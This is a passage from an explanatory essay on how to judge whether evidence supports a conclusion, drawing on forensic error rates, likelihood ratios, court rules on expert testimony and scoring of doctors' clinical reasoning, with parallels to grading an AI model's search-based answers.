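There is a good case for this view. An examiner who declines every difficult comparison will have an excellent error rate, like Method 1, but can harm an innocent suspect who needed an exclusion and got an "inconclusive" instead.

Alex Biedermann and Kyriakos Kotsoglou replied in 2021 that the proposal confuses what is true with what anyone can know. Two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or did not, and there is no third possibility for "inconclusive" to match. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler argued in the same year that an inconclusive result is a statement that the evidence is insufficient. They hold that it is neither correct nor incorrect, because it is not a claim about the source.

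Guyll and colleagues agree with these critics and add practical objections. Experts may disagree about whether evidence is sufficient, and the same expert may change their mind. A panel could also reach a firm but false conclusion and mark down an examiner who had sensibly answered "inconclusive". Or it could decide that a pair deserved "inconclusive" and mark down an examiner whose identification was true.

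Failing a true identification makes no sense if the mark is meant to measure accuracy, but it may be right if the mark is meant to measure reasoning, because a true identification that rests on too little evidence is a lucky success. Guyll and colleagues allow that such judgments could be useful in training, or for checking whether a decision suited the quality of the evidence.

Swofford and colleagues use the same distinction to resolve the dispute over inconclusive results. When they measure performance, they count an inconclusive result as neither correct nor incorrect and report it separately. When they assess conformance, they consider it appropriate if the evidence fell short of the method's written criteria for a firm answer, and inappropriate if the evidence met them. On this view, Dror and Scurich are right that some inconclusive results are unjustified, but wrong to add them to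 the error rate.

This solution needs a method with explicit criteria, but firearms examiners usually require only that the marks show "sufficient" agreement or disagreement. Some examiners in Guyll and colleagues' study often answered "inconclusive" when the guns were different, while others rarely or never did. In 201 of the 323 inconclusive results on different guns, the examiner reported that the marks disagreed, but not enough for an exclusion. Some laboratories forbid exclusions based on these fine marks alone, because wear, dirt or deliberate damage can make one gun leave different marks at different times. The table doesn't show whether a particular answer came from an examiner following such a rule or from one with no such rule, who might have been avoiding a difficult decision.

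### Recording the features as well as the conclusion

Studies that record only examiners' conclusions are often called black-box studies. They measure performance, but they can't show whether a correct conclusion had a good basis. In fingerprint work, the best-known example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011). Its 169 examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the comparisons where the prints came from different people, and wrongly excluded 7.5% of the true matches.

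The same group later studied how examiners reach their conclusions. For *Measuring what latent fingerprint examiners consider sufficient information for individualization determinations* (2014), they asked 170 examiners to mark the features they saw in each print and show which ones corresponded. Most of these features were minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits. Identifications differed from inconclusive results mainly in the number of corresponding minutiae the examiner marked, and the clarity of the prints explained little more of the difference.

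The examiners' conclusions fit the evidence they had marked. But different examiners marked different minutiae on the same prints, and one examiner's markings were a poor guide to whether another would declare a match. The number of corresponding points an examiner reports therefore depends partly on the examiner. Markings and conclusions may fit closely because the examiner found many points and so declared a match, or because the examiner became convinced of a match and then found more points.

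In the experiment described in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between analysis and comparison* (2015), examiners marked the crime-scene print before they saw the print to compare it with, which gives some evidence of the order in which they found features. Ulery and colleagues report that in about 90% of identifications, the examiner added or removed minutiae after seeing the second print. In the one false identification, the examiner had added almost all the corresponding minutiae after seeing the second print.

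Adding points after seeing a clear print isn't necessarily bad practice, because the clear print can draw the examiner's attention to real detail in a smudged one. But it can also lead the examiner to see what they expect, and someone who looked only at the final markings could not tell which had happened. The earlier markings show the difference, which is a reason to record the evidence before the examiner has an answer in mind.

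### How courts judge an expert's method

Judges face a similar problem when they decide whether a jury may hear an expert. They usually know less about the subject than the expert, and they are not supposed to decide the case themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to evaluate an expert's principles and methods, not the conclusions. The Court suggested asking, among other things, whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

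The court qualified this four years later in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, argued that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had contributed to his disease. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice given massive doses developed a different type of cancer. The court held that conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct, and that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

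Under *Joiner*, a judge can assess whether the evidence supports an expert's conclusion without deciding whether the conclusion is true. The mouse studies might have been excellent, and PCBs might have contributed to Joiner's cancer, but the weak point was the inference from the studies to the cause of his cancer. A judge can't assess that inference without looking at the conclusion. Similarly, a grader who wants to know whether a model's evidence supports its answer has to look at the answer, which creates a risk of bias discussed in a later section.

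Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs expert testimony. The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The requirement of reliable methods roughly corresponds to method performance, and that of reliable application to method conformance. A 2023 amendment added an explicit statement that the side offering the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements for the jury to weigh, when the judge should first have decided whether they were met.

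Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but it is less clear whether it applies when the system's output is presented by someone who only ran the system. In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same four requirements. Comments were mixed. Some people thought the problem had not yet arrived, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that it was already arising in criminal cases. Most thought the phrase "machine-generated" was too broad.

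In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but decided to hear from technical experts before moving it forward. A September report from U.S. Courts (2026) lists the rule as still under consideration. Even if the committee adopts it, the rule is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, regards the proposal as having failed. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he proposes extending the hearsay rules, which limit when witnesses may repeat other people's statements, to statements by AI. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI.

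Under the note attached to the revised draft, a judge should usually find that a system's method has not been shown to be reliable if nobody can explain how the system works. The side offering the evidence could make up for the missing explanation by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. The judge would also have to consider whether those tests took place in conditions similar enough to the case at hand. The model that accepts any page with the right bridge name would fail that condition if it had been tested only on unique names.

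### "Inconclusive" and "I don't know"

An AI that replies "I don't know" resembles an examiner who replies "inconclusive". Neither takes a position, and either can be giving an honest report of poor evidence or avoiding a hard question. The two-by-three table applies directly to AI when a question has two possible answers. Suppose a model checks 100 true statements and 100 false ones, and replies "I don't know" to 5 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. That reply gives a user some reason to doubt the statement, just as an inconclusive result on two cartridge cases was some evidence that different guns had fired them.

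A question such as "When did the bridge open?" fits less well because it has one true answer and many false ones. A benchmark of such questions therefore yields a single row with entries for right, wrong and no answer. OpenAI's figures for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini took this form. The row is still much better than one number. A model that always replied "I don't know" would have an error rate of zero, like Method 1, but the other two entries would show that it was useless.

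The parallel fails on conformance. Suppose one model finds only the Penholt page, notices that it describes the wrong town, and replies "I don't know". Another has the Aldermoor council's page open and gives the same reply. The second model seems to have failed in the way that worried Dror and Scurich. A laboratory with written criteria could settle the point by checking whether the evidence met them, but an AI often has no written procedure specifying how many pages it should read, or what a page must contain, before it answers. Swofford and colleagues doubt that laboratories without detailed procedures can show that their results come from a reliable method, and the same doubt applies to the AI. Test results for the AI as a whole remain useful, but they may stop applying when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its search tool, since each change may amount to a new method.

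Developers can write a procedure into a model's instructions, though graders can check some instructions far more easily than others. One such instruction is Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold for answering, but a grader can't tell from a single answer how confident the model was. An instruction to answer only from a page that names the right town is much easier to check, because the grader can open the page and look for the name. This check would catch the Penholt answer, but not the model that opened the council's page and would have answered 1931 whatever the page contained.

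## How do forensic scientists weigh support for a conclusion?

Forensic scientists use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly findings support a conclusion. It is the probability of the evidence if a proposition is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true. A ratio above 1 means the evidence supports the proposition, a ratio below 1 means it supports the alternative, and a ratio of 1 means it supports neither. Checking that an examiner followed the procedure doesn't measure this support.

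### How a ratio changes the odds

Call the proposition H, the alternative A and the evidence E. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, gives the probability of H once someone has seen E:

*P*(H given E) = *P*(E given H) × *P*(H) / *P*(E).

The same rule holds for A. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels *P*(E) and leaves

*P*(H given E) / *P*(A given E) = [*P*(H) / *P*(A)] × [*P*(E given H) / *P*(E given A)].

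In words, the odds after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the odds on a proposition start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The evidence turns up in 80% of cases where such a proposition is true and 4% of cases where it is false, a ratio of 20. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 500 cases, the proposition is true in 100 and false in 400. The evidence turns up in 80 of the true cases and 16 of the false ones, and 80 out of 96 is about 83%.

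Tests on known cases can supply the likelihood ratio for an examiner's verdict. In the cartridge-case study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners declared an identification for 93.4% of the pairs from the same gun and 0.56% of the pairs from different guns, a ratio of about 168. The ratio was about 0.18 for an "inconclusive" and 0.002 for an exclusion, though the exclusion figure depends on a single wrong exclusion and could easily be far off. Including more pairs from the same gun would change the share of identifications that are correct but not the likelihood ratio.

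### The prosecutor's fallacy

The 0.56% is the probability of an identification if the guns are different. A prosecutor needs the probability that the guns are different given an identification, and might mistake the 0.56% for it. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional.

The difference can be very large. Suppose 1,000 guns are equally likely to have fired a cartridge case, and the police happen to test one of them. The odds that it is the right gun start at 1 to 999. An identification raises them to 168 to 999, which still leaves about an 86% chance that the police have the wrong gun. If an examiner tested all 1,000 guns, they would probably identify the right one but would also identify five or six wrong ones.

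The police usually have other reasons to suspect someone, and these raise the starting odds. Weighing those reasons is the court's job, so an expert who reports only on the marks can't say how likely it is that the suspect's gun fired the shot. Joost van Egmond reported in the newspaper *Trouw* that Charles Berger of the Netherlands Forensic Institute has often had to disappoint lawyers on this point. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) suggests a standard paragraph for experts' reports, which explains that support for a proposition does not make it more likely than the alternative.

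A finding that is very unlikely if the suspect is innocent is still worthless as evidence if it is just as unlikely when the suspect is guilty. Barry George was convicted of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando after a trial in which the jury heard about a single particle of firearm residue from his coat. The prosecution's firearms expert later reconsidered the particle and put the probability of finding it at 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer, which gives a ratio of 1 (Jackson, Aitken and Roberts, 2014, *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*). The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007 because the jury might have been misled about the particle. The judge at the retrial excluded the particle evidence, and the jury acquitted George.

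### Three copies are one source

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Three independent web pages with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which would raise the odds from 1:4 to 2,000:1.

But suppose two of the pages copied the third. The copies will repeat the original's year whether it is right or wrong, so each copy has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is 20 × 1 × 1, or 20, and the odds are 5 to 1. Someone who treats the pages as independent will think the chance of error is 1 in 2,001 when it is 1 in 6.

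A second page that agrees with the first adds much less support if it may have copied the first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it did, and that otherwise it would give the same year 80% of the time if that year is right and 4% of the time if it is wrong. The probability that the pages agree is then 90% if the year is right and 52% if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio for the second page falls from 20 to 1.7.

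The Forensic Science Regulator warns of the same mistake when experts combine findings from different tests. An investigator or juror may not be able to tell whether the findings are independent, so the expert has to consider whether they are.

### Questions for a written conclusion

The *Guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), sets four requirements for reports that weigh evidence in any forensic field: balance, logic, robustness and transparency.

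A newer international standard, ISO 21043, has five parts: vocabulary, the recovery and storage of items, analysis, interpretation, and reporting (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025, *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*). The part on interpretation, ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), requires laboratories to have documented methods that suit their purpose. It also directs examiners to assess likelihood ratios and restricts when they may give a categorical opinion, which accepts or rejects a proposition outright.

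A reviewer can turn these requirements into questions about a written conclusion.

| Requirement | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Balance (ENFSI) | Does the writer name an alternative and consider how probable the findings would be if it were true? |
| Logic (ENFSI) | Does the writer give the probability of the findings given the proposition, and avoid reversing it? |
| Robustness (ENFSI) | Can the writer support each probability with data or documented experience? |
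| Transparency (ENFSI) | Could another expert follow every step from the findings to the conclusion? |
| Documented method (ISO) | Did the writer follow a written method, and record and justify any departure from it? |
| Suitable method (ISO) | Is there evidence that the method works for this kind of question? |
| Relevance (ISO) | Does the conclusion answer the question that the client asked? |
| Categorical opinions (ISO) | If the writer expresses no doubt, why would the findings be impossible under every alternative? |

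The reviewer can answer all of these questions without knowing whether the conclusion is true. For example, the statement "the residue is consistent with the suspect having fired the gun" lacks balance, because the residue may be just as consistent with the suspect having stood nearby.

ENFSI provides a similar audit template, in which an auditor marks each item "yes", "no" or "debatable". The items include whether the conclusion transposes the conditional and whether the propositions are still the ones the examiner set at the start. The template gives no figures on how often two auditors would agree. *Animal Species and Identity Testing*, a review of wildlife forensics, reports that no accrediting body yet assesses laboratories against the ISO standard, so official checks may be some time away.

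*Development and validation of a data quality index for forensic documentation* measured how closely two people agreed when scoring the completeness of Kenyan forms that record sexual and gender-based violence. It used kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 1.00 for items such as dates and contact details, but 0.60 for the survivor's main complaints and 0.63 for the circumstances of the incident. Judging whether a written account's reasoning is balanced is harder than judging whether the account is complete, so scorers will probably disagree about it at least as often.

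### Writing down expectations first

An examiner who sees the findings before estimating their probabilities can easily adjust the estimates to fit. The Forensic Science Service in England and Wales developed a procedure called case assessment and interpretation in the late 1990s to prevent this. The scientist learns the relevant circumstances and agrees with the client on the question to answer. Before examining anything, the scientist lists the possible findings and estimates how probable each would be under each proposition.

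In one of ENFSI's worked examples, police stopped a suspect, X, soon after someone fired a shotgun at a door. Before examining X's gloves, the scientist put the probability of finding gunshot residue at 90% if X fired the shot and 2% if X had nothing to do with it. The scientist also estimated how many characteristic particles there would be. The following table combines these estimates.

| Finding on the gloves | If X fired the shot | If X had nothing to do with it | Likelihood ratio |
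|---|---|---|---|
| No residue | 10% | 98% | 0.1 |
| 1 particle | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| 2 or 3 particles | 36% | 1% | 36 |
| More than 3 particles | 45% | 0.002% | 22,500 |

The laboratory found thirteen particles, so the ratio was 22,500. If it had found none, the table would have committed the scientist to reporting that the result favoured X by a factor of about ten. Jackson and colleagues describe how, without such a commitment, a scientist who finds no glass on a suspect's clothes may decide that the suspect must have stood further from the window when breaking it, and so overlook evidence of innocence.

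Scientists may revise their estimates later, for instance if the glass turns out to be a rare type, but ENFSI requires them to document the reason. If the examiner already knows the results, a colleague who hasn't seen them can make the estimates.

The procedure can also show that a test isn't worth doing. Scientists assessing George's case beforehand would have predicted that the coat would probably carry no particles, and that finding none would also have a ratio of 1.

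### Testing the ratios themselves

Testing an examiner's stated ratios on cases where the truth is known can show whether they are well calibrated. If they are, a ratio of 20 should turn up 20 times as often when the proposition is true as when it is false.

A common overall score is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or *C*llr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed in 2006 for systems that recognise speakers by their voices. With LR standing for the stated ratio, the formula is

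*C*llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over the true cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over the false cases].

Lower scores are better. An examiner who always states a ratio of 1 scores 1, so a score above 1 is worse than saying nothing. A stated ratio of 20 scores 0.07 if the proposition is true and 4.4 if it is false. A ratio of 1,000 scores almost 0 if the proposition is true but 10 if it is false, so the measure heavily penalizes exaggerated support for a false proposition.

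For the cartridge-case study, the formula gives a cost of about 0.16 when the ratio for each verdict is calculated from the study's own counts. This figure is somewhat optimistic because the ratios were tested on the same answers used to calculate them. If the examiners had presented each identification as certain, which means an infinite ratio, their five false identifications would have made the cost infinite.

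A poor score alone doesn't show whether the evidence was weak or the examiner overstated it. This is another reason to publish the full table of results, as Swofford and colleagues recommend.

### Are the numbers invented?

The ratio of 22,500 for X's gloves depends on the 0.002% in the last row of the table, an estimate that one in 50,000 innocent people would have more than three particles on their gloves. ENFSI's example attributes this estimate to the laboratory's own survey of clothing, but even a survey of several thousand garments would probably include no such case. If the true figure were 0.02%, the ratio would be 2,250.

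ENFSI accepts estimates based on experience if the examiner gives them as numbers, explains where they came from, and considers how different estimates would change the ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator is stricter. An examiner relying only on experience must express the ratio in words, and nobody may convert the words back into a number. The Regulator also thinks a single observation is unlikely to have a ratio above 1,000 without good data.

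Using words avoids false precision but makes the claim harder to test. A laboratory could still measure how strongly a phrase supports a proposition by counting how often its examiners use the phrase in known cases where the proposition is true and in those where it is false, as with the firearms verdicts. Some conclusions don't depend on exact figures. George's particle would have been worthless as evidence even if the true probability of finding it was 1 in 1,000, as long as that probability was the same under both propositions.

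### Which alternative?

A ratio compares only the propositions that the examiner chose. In ENFSI's example, if X said that he had not fired the shotgun but that the gunman had handed it to him afterwards, the same thirteen particles would give a ratio of about 1, because residue would be likely either way. The guideline warns that using "he had nothing to do with it" as the alternative can make the ratio as large as possible, and tells examiners to choose the alternative that best fits the issues in the case. When a suspect stays silent, the examiner may have to guess the defence, and should offer to redo the evaluation if the actual defence is different.

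In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) argue that the ISO standard lets examiners avoid this requirement by allowing a categorical opinion when they judge that the findings would be impossible under any alternative. But an examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun has usually compared it with very few other guns, and has ruled out the rest without examining them. Kotsoglou and Biedermann consider a more favourable reading, in which the condition is so strict that it should stop examiners from making categorical claims, but they reject it as idealistic because examiners themselves judge whether the condition is met.

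Forensic scientists also disagree about whether to address what someone did, as in X's case, or only where a trace came from. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, reports that SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, considers formal reporting on activities unsuitable for US criminal courts. But reporting only the source can mislead a jury. ENFSI gives the example of a man accused of a sexual assault who says that the victim's DNA reached his hands through ordinary social contact. He doesn't dispute that the DNA is the victim's, so a huge ratio in favour of that would be irrelevant, but a jury might take it as proof of the assault.

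### Will readers understand the ratio?

The Forensic Science Regulator worries that jurors will take a number to be more precise than the expert intended. Words can mislead them too. "Much more probable" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 on ENFSI's scale, but 100 to 1,000 on the Regulator's. One of ENFSI's examples uses "strong support" for ratios of 100 to 500, although the phrase means 1,000 to 10,000 on the guideline's scale. ENFSI also warns that readers may take "weak support" for one proposition to mean support for the other.

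Both bodies recommend giving the rough size of the ratio alongside the words, and the Regulator wants experts to print the whole scale. This should stop readers from confusing one scale with another, but they can still commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which is just as easy to do with a precise number.

### How likely was the page if the answer was false?

When the AI answers that the Aldermoor bridge opened in 1931, a reviewer can likewise ask how likely the page would be to give 1931 if the bridge had opened in another year.

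Suppose that, before the search, the bridge was equally likely to have opened in any of 50 years. Suppose also that a page about the right bridge gives the right year 98% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other 49 years. The table compares three pages the model might have read. These figures are illustrative.

| Page that gives 1931 | Probability of this if 1931 is right | Probability of this if 1931 is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that 1931 is right |
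|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Penholt page | 2% | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| One of ten pages about ten different Kestrel Bridges, picked without checking the town | 11.6% | 1.8% | 6.4 | 12% |
| The Aldermoor council's page | 98% | 0.04% | 2,400 | 98% |

The Penholt page would give 1931 whatever year the Aldermoor bridge opened, so its ratio doesn't depend on the invented figures. The page is as uninformative as the particle on George's coat.

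The page picked from ten supports 1931, but the answer is still probably wrong because 1931 started as only one of fifty possible years. A reviewer who took the ratio of 6.4 to mean that the answer was probably right would commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

The choice of alternative matters here too. A reviewer who considered only misprints would give the Penholt page almost as high a ratio as the council's page, because misprints are rare. To see that the Penholt page is worthless, the reviewer has to consider that it might describe another bridge.

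## How is a doctor's reasoning scored apart from the diagnosis?

Suppose a young woman tells a doctor she has a severe headache on the left side. This is typical of migraine, and a trainee who diagnoses migraine in every such patient will usually be right. But if she also has a fever and a stiff neck, she may have meningitis. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013) uses this case to explain how doctors weigh new findings against the diagnoses they have in mind. An examiner who marks only the diagnosis can't tell whether the trainee would have noticed the fever.

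Good reasoning can also lead to a wrong diagnosis, for instance when a rare disease looks exactly like a common one. A teacher who knows only that a trainee was wrong doesn't know what to correct. Medical educators have therefore spent decades trying to score the reasoning itself.

People who score a doctor's reasoning usually divide it into several tasks. The doctor gathers information, thinks of diseases that could explain it, and sums up the case in a sentence or two (the problem representation). The doctor then ranks the possible diagnoses in a list (the differential diagnosis), chooses the most likely one, justifies choosing it over the others, and plans tests and treatment.

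The 19 established ways of assessing these tasks fall into three groups. Ten are classroom examinations, such as multiple-choice questions and essays. Two are simulations, in which candidates deal with actors, mannequins or virtual patients. The other seven take place at work, where a supervisor might watch a trainee with a real patient, read the trainee's notes, or ask the trainee to think aloud.

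A group of medical educators reviewed 377 articles on these methods, then rated how well each method measures each task, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (its main focus). The table gives their average ratings for some of the methods.

| Method | Gathering information | Choosing the leading diagnosis | Justifying the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Key-feature questions | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
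| Script concordance test | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Essay questions | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Stations with actors as patients | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Written notes on a patient | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Thinking aloud | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

These ratings are opinions, not measurements. In the top row, the educators rated multiple-choice questions among the best ways to test whether a candidate can pick the right diagnosis, but useless for testing whether the candidate can justify it. One great advantage of such questions is that an examiner can give every candidate the same large set of cases, whereas a supervisor at work sees only the patients who happen to come in.

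### Scoring a doctor's notes

When a patient enters hospital, the admitting doctor writes a note that includes an assessment of what is wrong. The IDEA tool scores four parts of that assessment: the interpretive summary, the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives. It doesn't specify what a note must contain to earn each mark, so a team of doctors in New York wrote the Revised-IDEA tool, which does. They tried it on 252 admission notes by 30 doctors in training.

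| Part of the note | What earns marks | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | A concise account of the patient, the main risk factors and the course of the illness | 4 | 3.37 |
| Differential diagnosis | A ranked list that commits to the most likely diagnosis | 2 | 0.99 |
| Explanation | Reasons for the leading diagnosis | 2 | 0.88 |
| Alternatives | Reasons for and against the other diagnoses | 2 | 0.49 |

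Three of the doctors scored the same 50 notes, and their agreement was 0.84 on the intraclass correlation, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement. When the team used the older tool, agreement was 0.55, but that figure came from only 15 notes and its margin of error runs from below zero to 0.84. The team had also spent three rounds discussing their disagreements before scoring the 50 notes, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Doctors who had not helped write the tool might agree less.

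The team counted a score of 6 or more out of 10 as high quality, and 53% of the notes reached it. They set this cut-off by the Hofstee method, in which each judge names the lowest and highest acceptable pass marks and the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. The cut-off is a compromise between these limits and the actual scores, so it depends partly on how many failures the judges would tolerate. A note can also pass without giving any reasons, because full marks for the summary and the list add up to 6.

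The developers rated whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, which is the biggest limitation for anyone hoping to detect lucky answers. They read only the assessment and plan, without the rest of the patient's record. If a doctor had reported an abnormal chest X-ray as normal and reasoned well from that mistake, the note could have scored 10. The trace that cites the Penholt page would score well for the same reason. The developers intended supervising doctors, who know the patient, to check accuracy too, but the score of 0.84 doesn't measure how well those doctors would agree on accuracy.

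A low score is also hard to interpret, because a busy doctor may consider an alternative without writing it down. In *Transformation and articulation of clinical data to understand students’ clinical reasoning*, Deschênes, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that thinking aloud appears to reveal more than written notes, especially when the notes are sparse.

### Scoring a spoken presentation

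The Assessment of Reasoning Tool, from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, is for teachers to use when a trainee presents a case. The teacher judges whether the trainee gathered information with particular diagnoses in mind, summed up the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses, chose sensible tests, and reflected on their own thinking. The first four are rated minimal, partial or complete, while reflection has only two levels.

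Under the tool's criteria, a differential diagnosis should include any disease too dangerous to miss. But trainees get no credit for ordering more tests for such a disease when it is extremely unlikely, so they can't score well by investigating everything.

The tool's developers had planned to assess whether the trainee recalled the right mental picture of each disease, but they dropped this item because a teacher can't observe it by listening. They mainly wanted to help teachers give feedback. In the first trial, they asked ten teachers for their opinions of the tool but didn't measure how closely the teachers' scores agreed.

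In *Assessment of Clinical Reasoning During a High Stakes Medical Student OSCE*, Siegelman, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) adapted the tool for an exam that students must pass. Each of 136 students saw four actors playing patients and wrote a note after each encounter. Raters gave separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the problem representation, the ranked diagnoses and the next steps. The researchers left out reflection because a written note can't show it.

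The problem representation separated the students most clearly. Students who passed the reasoning part earned 88% of the marks for it on average, borderline students 44%, and those who failed 13%. Part of that gap arises because the problem representation counts towards the total used to group the students. The failing group was also small, with only seven students. Siegelman and colleagues say agreement between raters still needs to improve.

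### Essays and key features

In a diagnostic justification essay, the candidate explains how the findings led to the diagnosis and why the alternatives fit less well. Marks depend on whether the candidate uses the evidence to tell the diagnoses apart, which resembles ENFSI's requirement of balance. Listing only the findings that support pneumonia is not enough, because many of them may fit heart failure equally well.

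Such an essay defends a diagnosis, but the candidate may have reached it in another way. A student who recognised the disease at a glance can still write a textbook justification, much as Miss Not could have recited the evidence against Mr Mansour. The reliability of the marks depends on the graders and on how precisely the marking scheme specifies what they should look for.

Key-feature questions avoid most of this marking. A key feature is a critical step in solving a particular problem, and each case has two or three questions only about those steps. For example, a headache that reaches full force almost instantly is a key feature in diagnosing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The candidate earns marks for recognising what such a finding requires, but not for routine steps any candidate would take. In the bridge example, the key feature would be checking which town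 the page describes.

Researchers usually report the reliability of these tests as Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when the questions rank candidates consistently. In *An innovative method to assess clinical reasoning skills*, Amini, Moghadami and colleagues (2011) found an alpha of 0.83 for 20 key-feature questions in a national competition for Iranian medical students. They cite earlier figures of 0.49, 0.65 and 0.80, the last for a four-hour examination. But a high alpha doesn't show that the questions measure reasoning. If a question lists the possible next steps, candidates may recognize the right one when they would have forgotten it at the bedside.

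### How the script concordance test works

In the script concordance test, candidates weigh one piece of evidence at a time. The name comes from the theory that doctors store what they know about each disease in a mental "script" of typical causes, symptoms and findings.

1. The candidate reads a short case that leaves room for doubt. In an example from Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, a 63-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with weakness on her left side.
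2. The test proposes a diagnosis, such as a brain abscess.
3. It adds a finding, such as dental work a month ago.
4. The candidate says how the finding affects the diagnosis, on a scale from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no effect) to +2 (much more likely).
5. The examiner compares the answer with those of a panel of experienced doctors who took the same test separately.

The panel's most popular answer earns 1 point. Any other answer earns the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular one. If nine of 15 doctors choose +1, four choose +2 and two choose 0, then +1 earns 1 point, +2 earns 4/9 of a point and 0 earns 2/9.

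| Candidate's answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who chose it | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Points | 0 | 0 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 9/9 = 1 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

The test gives partial credit because experienced doctors often disagree when the evidence is unclear, and a minority view can still be reasonable. Test writers look for questions on which the panel's answers cluster around one option without being unanimous. If the panel is unanimous, the question works like an ordinary multiple-choice question, and if the answers are scattered across the whole scale, the question is probably ambiguous.

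*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends at least 15 panel members for important examinations and reports little benefit beyond 20. It also recommends roughly three questions per case. Lubarsky and colleagues say a test needs about 25 such cases to reach an alpha of 0.75 to 0.80, and candidates need about an hour to answer them.

An answer on this scale is roughly a likelihood ratio, with 0 meaning a ratio of 1 and a positive answer meaning a ratio above 1. In some versions of the scale, however, +2 means "much more likely", which describes how strongly the finding supports the diagnosis. In others it means "certain or almost certain", which describes how probable the diagnosis is after the finding, and so also depends on how probable it was before. A strong finding for a very rare disease might deserve +2 on the first scale and only +1 on the second.

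The test covers a small part of reasoning, because it supplies both the diagnosis to consider and the finding to weigh. Lubarsky and colleagues, who support the test, accept that saying it evaluates clinical reasoning is in a sense misleading, and describe it as a measure of one outcome of that reasoning. Candidates also give no reasons for their answers, so they can get this step right by luck. The test is therefore still a kind of answer-only grading, applied to a single step instead of the final diagnosis.

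In *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson checked how often students earned credit despite faulty reasoning. They asked 209 Australian medical students to write down their reasoning before choosing each answer, and compared it with the experts' reasoning. Only six of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit rested on faulty reasoning, as did four of the 700 that earned partial credit.

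This rate is remarkably low, and there are reasons to doubt it would hold elsewhere. The cases were fairly simple, and having to write an explanation first may have discouraged guessing. One researcher judged all the explanations, and nobody else's scores were available for comparison. Wan and colleagues also describe an earlier study of doctors training in paediatrics, which did find correct answers based on incorrect reasoning.

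The explanations also exposed a faulty question. Students had to judge whether relief from antacids made an endoscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, more or less appropriate for a man with three days of stomach pain. The panel's most common answer was "much less", but many students assumed that the pain was a recurring problem and answered "more". They earned no points, even though their reasoning made sense under that assumption. The researchers rewrote the question to make clear that the man had never had such pain before.

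### Is the panel right?

A panel's vote measures opinion, so a candidate who shares an expert's mistake earns partial credit for it. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* describes questions that the test's developers rejected because the panel disagreed. It attributes some of the disagreement to ambiguous questions and some to slips in filling in the form, but also reports that some experts were "simply wrong" on some questions.

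The scoring can also reward contradictory answers. Suppose eight doctors think a finding makes a diagnosis more likely and five think it becomes less likely. A candidate who chooses the minority answer earns 0.63 points, even though at least one of the two groups must have the direction wrong.

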